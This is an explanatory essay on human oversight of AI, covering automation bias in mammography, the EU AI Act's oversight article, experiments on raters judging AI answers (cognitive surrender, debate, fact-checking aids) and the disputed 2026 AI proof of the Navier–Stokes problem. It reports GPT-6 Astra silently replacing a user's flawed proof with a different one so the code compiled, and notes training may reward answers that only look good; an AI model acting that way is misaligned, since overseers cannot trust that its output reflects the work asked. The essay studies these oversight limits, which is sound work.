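The benefit depends on what the overseer does afterwards. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer. A radiologist on her own would find 70 of the cancers, a program flags 80, and their errors are independent. The program then flags 56 of the cancers she would find and 24 she would miss. She would find 14 of the 20 it doesn't flag.

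Now suppose she sees the flags first. She acts on 90% of them, which catches 72 cancers, but she looks less carefully at everything else and finds only seven of the 14, for a total of 79. The table compares this with what happens if she commits first and then sees the flags.

| What the radiologist does | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| **Reads alone** | 70 |
| **Sees the program's flags first** | 79 |
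| **Commits first, keeps her own findings, accepts 90% of new flags** | 92 |
| **Commits first, drops half of the findings the program didn't flag, accepts 90% of new flags** | 85 |
| **Commits first, keeps her own findings, accepts 25% of new flags** | 76 |

In this example, the radiologist can get the best result by committing to an answer before seeing the program's flags. But if she becomes attached to that answer and rejects most of the program's corrections, she does worse than if she had seen the flags first. If she keeps all her own findings, she has to accept at least 38% of the new flags for committing first to be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and they would be worse with a less accurate program or a more stubborn radiologist.

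Giving their own answer first does not stop people from deferring to a machine. Participants in the simulated drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues answered first and still often deferred to the robot. But they could recheck their answer only against a fading memory of a photograph, whereas a radiologist can look at the mammogram again.

Some breast-screening programmes already work in a similar way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything. This worked better than two radiologists alone. A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, used software with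 a "safety net" that alerts a radiologist after she judges a suspicious examination normal. We can't tell from either study how much of the benefit came from the order of work and how much from having an additional good reader. That would require a trial in which the same radiologists used the same program in both orders.

The remedy also takes time, since every disagreement calls for another look, and it would be awkward during a colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to go over the same stretch of bowel twice. It is also easy to undermine. In a system like MASAI's, a radiologist who knows that a colleague will read the same examination also knows that the AI gave it the top score. Jurors seem to approve of the remedy, though, which is an advantage for radiologists. A hospital that adopted it would also have a record of who was right in each disagreement, which it could use to show radiologists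 when their overrides help.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, stop the system safely and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

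None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some decisions about public benefits. The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the group in which the Act originally placed medical devices.

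Awareness of automation bias probably does little to prevent it. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Warnings also did not stop people in the simulated drone and Volvo experiments from relying too much on the machine. These results show that warnings do not eliminate the problem. To find out whether warnings reduce it, researchers would have to compare people who were warned with similar people who were not.

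How the warning is worded may matter. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite Kunar and Watson's *Framing the fallibility of computer-aided detection aids cancer detection* (2023), whose title gives the result. Dratsch recommends showing users the system's confidence level for each suggestion. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports his view that people are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their own decisions. The experiments with jurors suggest a risk in relying on accountability, since a radiologist who fears a lawsuit may feel safest agreeing with the program.

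The Allegheny screeners had no warning about the fault, but they had the original records, the caller's account and years of experience working without the score. Article 14 would let an overseer reject a wrong score, but it does not expressly require that she have separate access to the evidence, or time to read it, before she decides.

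## Judging AI answers beyond one's own knowledge

Unlike an Allegheny screener with a family's records, someone judging an AI system's answer about surgery or contract law may have every relevant source in front of her and still not know enough to spot a mistake. AI developers put many people in this position by paying them to rate a model's answers. The developers then use the ratings to train and test the model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, that if the raters cannot tell good answers from bad ones, training may reward answers that only look good.

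Suppose raters compare a clumsy right answer with a fluent wrong one, and each rater prefers the fluent one 60% of the time. Training on these ratings pushes the model towards fluent mistakes. Asking more raters makes this worse, because a majority of 11 independent raters will prefer the wrong answer about 75% of the time. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight, though Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. Much of this work uses AI to help people judge AI answers.

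### Cognitive surrender

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven problems that they could have solved themselves. The problems came from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

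Some participants had a ChatGPT chatbot next to each question, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

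The table shows how many questions participants answered correctly in two of the three experiments. The last two columns include questions on which they chose not to consult the chatbot.

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| **Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| **Experiment 3, bonus and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

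Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender: adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from using AI as a tool while still thinking for oneself. Their experiments cannot fully separate the two, because they count following any wrong answer from the chatbot as surrender, even if the participant read its explanation carefully and found it convincing.

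The figure of 79.8% also overstates the harm, since many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. In the first experiment, wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If the whole drop came from the 53% of questions on which people consulted the chatbot, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 percentage points. So about a third of the wrong answers that people followed replaced a right one.

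The chatbot was wrong half the time, yet people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right overall, compared with 45.8% for those without. At these rates, access would help on average if the chatbot were right more than about 36% of the time. Access would do more damage if the chatbot made mistakes that people would not have made themselves.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more of the wrong AI answers.

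The second experiment added a 30-second limit per question for about half of its 485 participants. Without AI, accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with the limit. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the time limit was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed right answers slightly more often. The experiment cannot show how much of this improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. That matters when nobody knows the answers, because an employer can still pay raters more but cannot immediately tell them whether they were right.

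Even with the bonus and feedback, people did much worse when the chatbot was wrong (45.5%) than without it (64.2%). In a pooled analysis of 1,372 participants, including a small additional online group, people followed the chatbot on 73.2% of the questions where they consulted it and it was wrong. Those who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely.

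Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is better than oneself may be the best policy. Their participants were probably familiar with chatbots that were right far more than half the time, and nobody told them that the one in the experiment was different. The first experiment therefore shows what happens when trust is misplaced, but not that people were unreasonable to trust the chatbot at first.

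### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A rater who cannot judge an answer should be able to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit they don't know. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and a model that got nearly all of the questions wrong.

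In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask for its advice. In a replication, these figures were 44% and 3%. Two more experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
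|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment with confidence ratings, unpaid** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| **Experiment with confidence ratings, paid** | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Experiment with reminders of the stakes, unpaid** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Experiment with reminders of the stakes, paid** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Payment made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately when AI was available. In the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, it also made them somewhat more willing to decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would affect this willingness less when AI was available, but they found no such difference. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people still declined to answer only 1% of the questions without payment and 7% with it.

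Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 among unpaid participants, and from 37.7 to 73.5 among paid ones. This explains much of their reluctance to decline. When gains and losses are equal, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who is 73.5% confident should answer. But the paid participants with AI were right 17% of the time, which would lose them about 38 cents over six questions. Their main mistake was being so confident in the answers.

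Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain their results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know it was usually wrong, and whether they were sensible to trust it depends on what they knew. Newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest question, so a person who trusted one of them would often have done well.

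Press summaries can make the effect look more uniform than it was. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that the share of declined questions fell from 44% to 3% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%, but these figures come from different experiments. When the researchers measured confidence, the share of declined questions fell from 17% to 1%. They suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

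### Experts who rejected right answers

People can also make too little use of good advice. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes a different study, conducted with the University of Pavia, in which people used advice less than they could have.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found something similar among people with a lot of relevant knowledge. They recruited 23 experienced trivia players to compete in teams with AI systems. On one type of question, the team agreed on its own answer before seeing answers from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Working in this order might also help radiologists.

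The teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and abandoned their own correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7%. They missed correct answers much more often, 64.5% of the time, when one of the two AI systems agreed with their original mistake. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Keeping their answer may also have been reasonable, because two answers agreed and only one differed.

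When the team and an AI system disagreed, choosing by the system's stated confidence was hardly better than chance. Players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, though coherent reasoning was a better sign of a right answer. Even so, the teams and AI did better together than either did alone, and the teams improved with practice. These players knew a great deal about the subjects and soon learned which systems made mistakes, advantages that a non-surgeon rating surgical answers does not have.

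### A successful method that may not last

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who discussed difficult multiple-choice questions with an unreliable AI model answered more accurately than either people alone or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information, which suggested that ordinary conversation could help people judge a model that knew more than they did.

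In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. On the test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. This suggests that many answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

The gain from this strategy is easy to calculate. If a rater thinks she knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions, is right on a share *h* of those, and the model is right on a share *m* of the same questions, then compared with always accepting the model's answer she gains

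*k* × (*h* − *m*).

Suppose an overseer answers the questions she thinks she knows and defers to the model on the rest. She thinks she knows 30% of the answers and is right on 95% of those. If the model is right on 70% of those same questions, she gains 7.5 percentage points over always deferring. If the model improves to 95%, she gains nothing, and if it reaches 99%, she does slightly worse. Harder questions also reduce the gain. If she thinks she knows only 5% of the answers and the model is still right on 70% of them, she gains 1.25 points. The strategy works because she knows things that the model doesn't, and it gives her no way to judge the model's answers to the other questions.

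The reanalysis is not conclusive, because people may have sent more messages about harder questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong. The strategy also does not explain the second part of the 2022 experiment, which asked about long stories that participants did not have time to read. For those questions, Recchia and colleagues found no clear relationship between conversation length and accuracy. Participants could not have known the answers beforehand, so some of the original gain may have come from the conversation itself.

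### Research that confirmed wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could expect to do much better than chance without help. In the first experiment, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and half of them also saw AI-generated arguments for both answers. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions. People who only talked to it were right on 69%, significantly less often than if they had always accepted its answer. Those who also saw the arguments were right on 73%.

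In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without AI. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 74% without its guidance and 73% with it. Together they did about 1,700 hours of research, but they would have scored at least as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

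After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4. One participant who could not understand the legal sources wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The guidance did little to help. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the guidance's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

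Recchia and colleagues interpret the growing confidence as confirmation bias, but some of the increase could be justified. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research finds no contradiction for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A rater who finds no contradiction should then raise her confidence from 75% to about 78%, whether or not the answer is right. To measure the bias, researchers would need a group that did the same research without first seeing the AI's answer.

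The research had some value, because confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right than when it was wrong. But participants found too little evidence against the wrong answers to reject them reliably. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, and non-experts would probably find the remaining ones even harder to spot, so there is little reason to expect this kind of guidance to work better with such a model.

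### Showing raters the evidence

Jain and colleagues worked on a task where evidence was easier to find. Raters had to decide whether 1,918 sentences from the responses of Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The researchers built a fact-checking model that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among several. (Majority voting helped here because most raters were right more often than not.)

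The researchers first divided the sentences between the model and the raters according to the model's confidence. They ran the model many times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts on these sentences and the model's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone.

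They then tested whether help from the same model could make raters more accurate on those 280 sentences. Nine groups saw different parts of its output, and a tenth worked unaided. The table shows the share of sentences individual raters judged correctly in four of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI help** | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
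| **Search results and selected quotations** | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| **Quotations, reasoning and verdicts** | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| **Two full outputs with opposite verdicts** | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Jain and colleagues counted raters as over-reliant if AI help made them less accurate on sentences that the model had got wrong. Full outputs with a single verdict caused over-reliance. (The 45% in the table follows from the group's other two results and the model's accuracy.) These raters' accuracy rose the most when the model was right and fell the most when it was wrong, so overall they did not do significantly better than unaided raters. Adding the model's confidence score did not fix the over-reliance.

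Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so a rater could use them without accepting the model's conclusion. She still depended on the model to choose them, and a one-sided selection could mislead her. But using the quotations is closer to verification than accepting the model's verdict, because the web pages are evidence from outside the model.

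Warnings and bonus pay did little to prevent over-reliance on the model. Raters read in several places that its output could be misleading. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by judging at least 80% of the sentences correctly. Unaided raters became more accurate on the sentences that the model got wrong, but the bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts.

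### Two opposing arguments

Another proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate. Supporters hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, because the opponent can point out the flaws in a false claim. The judge would then only need to recognise these flaws, not find them herself.

Neither of the simple versions described above clearly helped. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, people who saw both arguments scored 73%, no better than the model's own 75%. At Google DeepMind, seeing two opposing outputs did not make raters rely more on wrong verdicts, but raters did not learn anything useful from them either. Raters may have ignored the outputs because they had twice as much text to read as in any other version. Both experiments used a single round of arguments, and the Google DeepMind model had not been trained to argue both sides. The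 results are therefore weak evidence about longer debates between systems trained for the purpose.

Earlier studies that found debate helped human judges compared it with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always trusts such an adviser is right 50% of the time, so debate looks very successful if it raises this to 70%. But if the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, a judge who is right 70% of the time after a debate would do better to accept the adviser's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with a method like debate than with the plain advice of a leading model that chose its own answer.

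Debate might still become more useful as models improve, because a more capable opponent can find mistakes that the judge would miss. But the model defending the wrong answer would also argue better, so the benefit depends on whether the side defending the correct answer keeps its advantage. Experiments with today's models cannot settle that for much stronger ones.

### Better raters, better models

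The raters at Google DeepMind improved more with practice than they had with any form of AI help. By a later round, individual raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences. In that round, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues had earlier reached 91.3% accuracy by combining the model's verdicts with a majority vote of raters who saw quotations. Some of these raters had taken part in previous rounds, so practice may account for part of that gain.

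Dividing the work between the model and people still helped in the later round, reaching 90.3% accuracy without AI assistance. But only about 111 of the model's roughly 236 mistakes were among the 280 sentences that went to people. No person checked the other 125 or so, because the model had been more confident about them. Even perfect raters could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. As models improve, there may be fewer sentences on which people do better, and the benefit disappears if the model is confident about its remaining mistakes.

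Testing any of these methods also requires someone who knows the right answers. Trained fact-checkers supplied them for the Gemini sentences, and subject experts did so for the questions on law and surgery. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI approaches or exceeds the ability of experts. Researchers might then be able to tell that a method makes raters agree more often or feel more confident, but not whether it makes them more accurate. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes verify an answer by checking a formal proof, but there is no such test for advice about surgery.

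## Mathematicians and proofs they cannot follow

In September 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof because a computer had checked it, though hardly any of them could follow it. Many were still unhappy, some because an AI system had found a proof before people did, and others because of how the company behind the system had behaved.

### Two proofs too long to check by hand

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements, which took the computer more than 1,000 hours to check. Nobody could repeat the computer's work by hand, and some mathematicians doubted that it counted as a proof.

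Thomas Hales met the same difficulty in 1998 with the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use for oranges. His proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could not certify all the calculations. A leading journal published it in 2005. Hales wanted more certainty, so he led a project to rewrite the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, and the project finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done this for the four-colour theorem in 2005.

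### What a formal proof establishes

Lean is a newer programming language for this kind of checking. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and a proof in very small steps. A core program then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked, and if one doesn't, the code will not compile. An author can skip a step by typing the keyword "sorry" or add an axiom of her own, so a reader has to check that the finished code contains neither.

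It doesn't matter who wrote the code. An AI system can argue persuasively for a wrong answer about contract law, but persuasion can't make a false step in a proof compile. A successful check therefore fully verifies the proof, and anyone with a computer can repeat it.

Somebody still has to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean can verify that the theorem follows from the definitions but not that the definitions mean what the reader thinks they mean. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, for example, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A careless author could write a proof that subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result, and Lean would accept it. For most famous problems, reading the statement and its definitions is far less work than reading the proof.

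### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to these equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put the question on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

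OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company reached its answer. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and it set a new, unreleased model to work on all those still open. Nearly 100 AI agents soon solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, and its staff passed the most useful ideas between groups of agents. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 produced a proof. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to write a Lean version and check it.

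The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, shrinking as it speeds up, so that its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth external force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force in two of its four versions, and an answer to any one version is enough. The proof does not settle whether a fluid could break down this way without such a force.

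The speed of the formal check was almost as remarkable as the proof. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) starts from a 2005 estimate that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166 pages of OpenAI's paper would take 132,800 hours, or about 66 years for one person working full time. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it, formalising the paper would take more than three years.

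### Believing it and learning little

Mathematicians believed the result mainly because of the Lean code. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that the code had compiled as expected and that "the community seems to have the consensus that it is correct". Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" a proof's correctness.

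This trust had a good basis, because mathematicians knew how Lean works. They knew very little about OpenAI's unreleased model, but they didn't need to trust it, just as a shopkeeper doesn't need to trust a customer whose banknote she can test.

They believed the result but struggled to learn from the paper. "The paper is not written for humans," Gómez-Serrano told NPR, adding that it didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". James Maynard of the University of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". He had been working on the same problem and was in a dispute with OpenAI, but he was also unhappy with the writing in his own paper, which he had rushed out with a lot of help from AI.

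A much smaller theorem shows what they were missing. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The theorem is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. A reader who knows only that Lean has accepted it can safely use it, but she can't say whether it would still hold if −1 were replaced by −2. A reader who sees that

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1)

can say at once that it would not. The square is never negative, so the sign depends on *x* + 1, and *p*(*x*) is negative for every *x* below −1. She also knows that it is zero only at −1 and 1, and she has a method to try on other polynomials.

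Mathematicians hoped to gain this kind of understanding from Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster said that deeper insight into the equations would probably yield "a new toolkit" for complicated flows and, in time, better models of turbulence. At a symposium covered in The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*, the mathematician Terence Tao proposed judging a proof by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". The Navier–Stokes proof had not yet met that standard, even though it was almost certainly right.

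### The code and the paper do not match

Anyone who wanted to understand the proof had to start with the 166-page paper. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean's check did not cover this paper, though it was easy to assume that it did.

They demonstrate the problem with the theorem about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that gets the factors the wrong way round:

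*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)².

At *x* = 0 this product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. The bad proof also claims that both factors are non-negative whenever *x* is −1 or more, although *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot instead found the correct factors and proved the theorem properly, and its code compiled. A user who checked only that the code compiled would have concluded that her own argument was right.

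In a second example, the chatbot replaced a correct argument about matrices with a different correct one. Giving a system the task of producing code that compiles encourages this, because if a step in the original is wrong or awkward, a different proof of the same theorem meets the goal just as well.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code. One lemma in the paper limits the size of the first *m* derivatives of a function using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code uses *m* + 5, so it assumes more and is weaker. This is not a typing error, because the two versions sum different infinite series and the extra derivative appears in several related Lean results. The paper also limits the effect of pressure with a formula that contains one quantity. The Lean formula contains a second quantity, and the code reaches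 that formula by a different argument.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because the code compiles with its own weaker estimates, which shows that they were enough. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper could contain a mistake that the Lean check would not reveal, but they do not claim to have found one.

| Claim | Does the compiled code establish it? | What a person still has to do |
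|---|---|---|
| **The theorem as stated in Lean is true** | Yes | Confirm that the code has no skipped steps or added axioms |
| **That theorem answers the prize problem** | No | Compare the Lean statement and definitions with the official problem |
| **The argument in the 166-page paper is correct** | No | Referee the paper, or show that the code follows it |

A mathematician who only wants to cite the theorem can do so with confidence, but one who borrows the lemma about derivatives for her own research has to check it herself or use the weaker Lean version. Mathematicians often value a proof more for its methods than for its conclusion, so the unchecked part may be the one they most want.

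OpenAI replied that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). This is plausible and would explain the mismatches without any error in the paper. But OpenAI also concedes the main point, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one. OpenAI had described its code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. Read narrowly, that covers only the final theorems, but a reader could easily take it to include the argument.

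Bastounis and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can do. Their claim concerns a method that would work for every text. Programmers can often prove that a particular program stops, and mathematicians can likewise compare a particular paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did so for parts of this one, and GPT-6 Astra helped by pointing out the missing derivative in under four minutes. They could rely on that because anyone could compare the two formulas.

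### Distress at being surpassed

Some of the reactions would have been the same if OpenAI had behaved perfectly. Coda Story describes mathematicians at every level as "reeling" and quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that it would probably become "very difficult for humans to compete with AI at solving mathematical problems".

Gowers's group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that AI systems can now prove interesting theorems without insights from that study, so "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared". He still considers the research worthwhile, and he doesn't accuse anybody of taking that motivation from him.

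Other mathematicians thought the distress was misplaced. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls the anxiety legitimate but attached to "the wrong loss". In his view, theorems and proofs were only ever the residue of mathematical work, and its real product is human understanding, which a machine that generates proofs does not supply.

This may comfort a mathematician who works mainly to understand. It offers less to one who wants to solve problems, and Gowers insists that there are many such people, himself included. He sees a spectrum from people who value understanding because it helps them solve problems to people who value problems because they lead to understanding. For those near the problem-solving end, Collas has identified the right loss, because they have lost the part they cared about most.

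Until recently, a new proof was good evidence that its author understood something, and universities gave credit accordingly. In *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sanderson (2026) argues that this no longer works when a machine can produce a proof that nobody understands. He proposes giving similar credit for "motivated explanations", which would reward the person who makes a proof like OpenAI's intelligible. But judging an explanation is more subjective than judging a proof, and Lean cannot help with it.

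Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, works without AI and avoids reading text that it generated. In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, he compared his mathematical ideas to children and said he did not want his children "to be educated by AI". A lower error rate would not change his mind, because his objection does not depend on the machine's accuracy.

A few people were delighted. Michael Freedman, another Fields medallist, told the Stanford symposium that having verified proofs of results that mathematicians care about but do not understand would be "kind of like space aliens landing". He counted it among the most exciting things that could happen. His excitement and Scholze's unease do not come from a disagreement about whether the proofs are right.

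### Anger at the companies

Buckmaster was not opposed to AI, but he objected to OpenAI's conduct. He and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had used OpenAI's chatbot in their research on fluids. He told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. He also said OpenAI had offered to put his name on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* takes its title from a remark he says he heard at a meeting with OpenAI employees on 6 September.

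OpenAI gives a different account. It says it contacted the two men to offer a joint announcement recognising their priority, and learned only then that they had solved a related problem rather than Navier–Stokes itself. It denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before it was public, and points out that the proofs differ considerably. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

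Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right about the meetings, but OpenAI's own account confirms that a rumour about other people's work prompted the race. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use such companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. A mathematician who types an idea into a chatbot has to trust the company, because she can't see what happens to her data afterwards, and Lean, which can check her proof, can't check whether the company keeps its promise.

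On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It makes both kinds of complaint. The signatories call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that mass-producing true-or-false statements "could destroy fertile ground". They would have reason to worry about this even if the companies behaved politely. They also object that companies announce solutions "in a rush", without a proper write-up or credit for earlier work. The companies could correct these faults. The signatories do not reject AI, and they accept that it could speed up "genuine mathematical study and understanding".

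This was a considerable change for Tao. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. He now called the video "that infamous advertisement" and criticised companies for racing to build powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society". Maynard, who also signed, told NPR that the episode could have shown how well people and AI work together, but "because of the decisions of humans involved" it became a "scrappy, messy battle".

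Gowers agreed that there was a crisis but did not sign the declaration, because it seemed to treat understanding as the only proper goal. He worried that mathematicians would become bitterly divided. Four days after the declaration was published, Scholze, who had signed it, and Jacob Tsimerman, who had not, sat on a panel about AI at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum with Geordie Williamson and Michael Harris. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that the panellists took the stage with some discomfort, and describes elite mathematicians as clashing over OpenAI's claim.

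OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on reviewing and publishing results. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the declaration. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on how fast to proceed.

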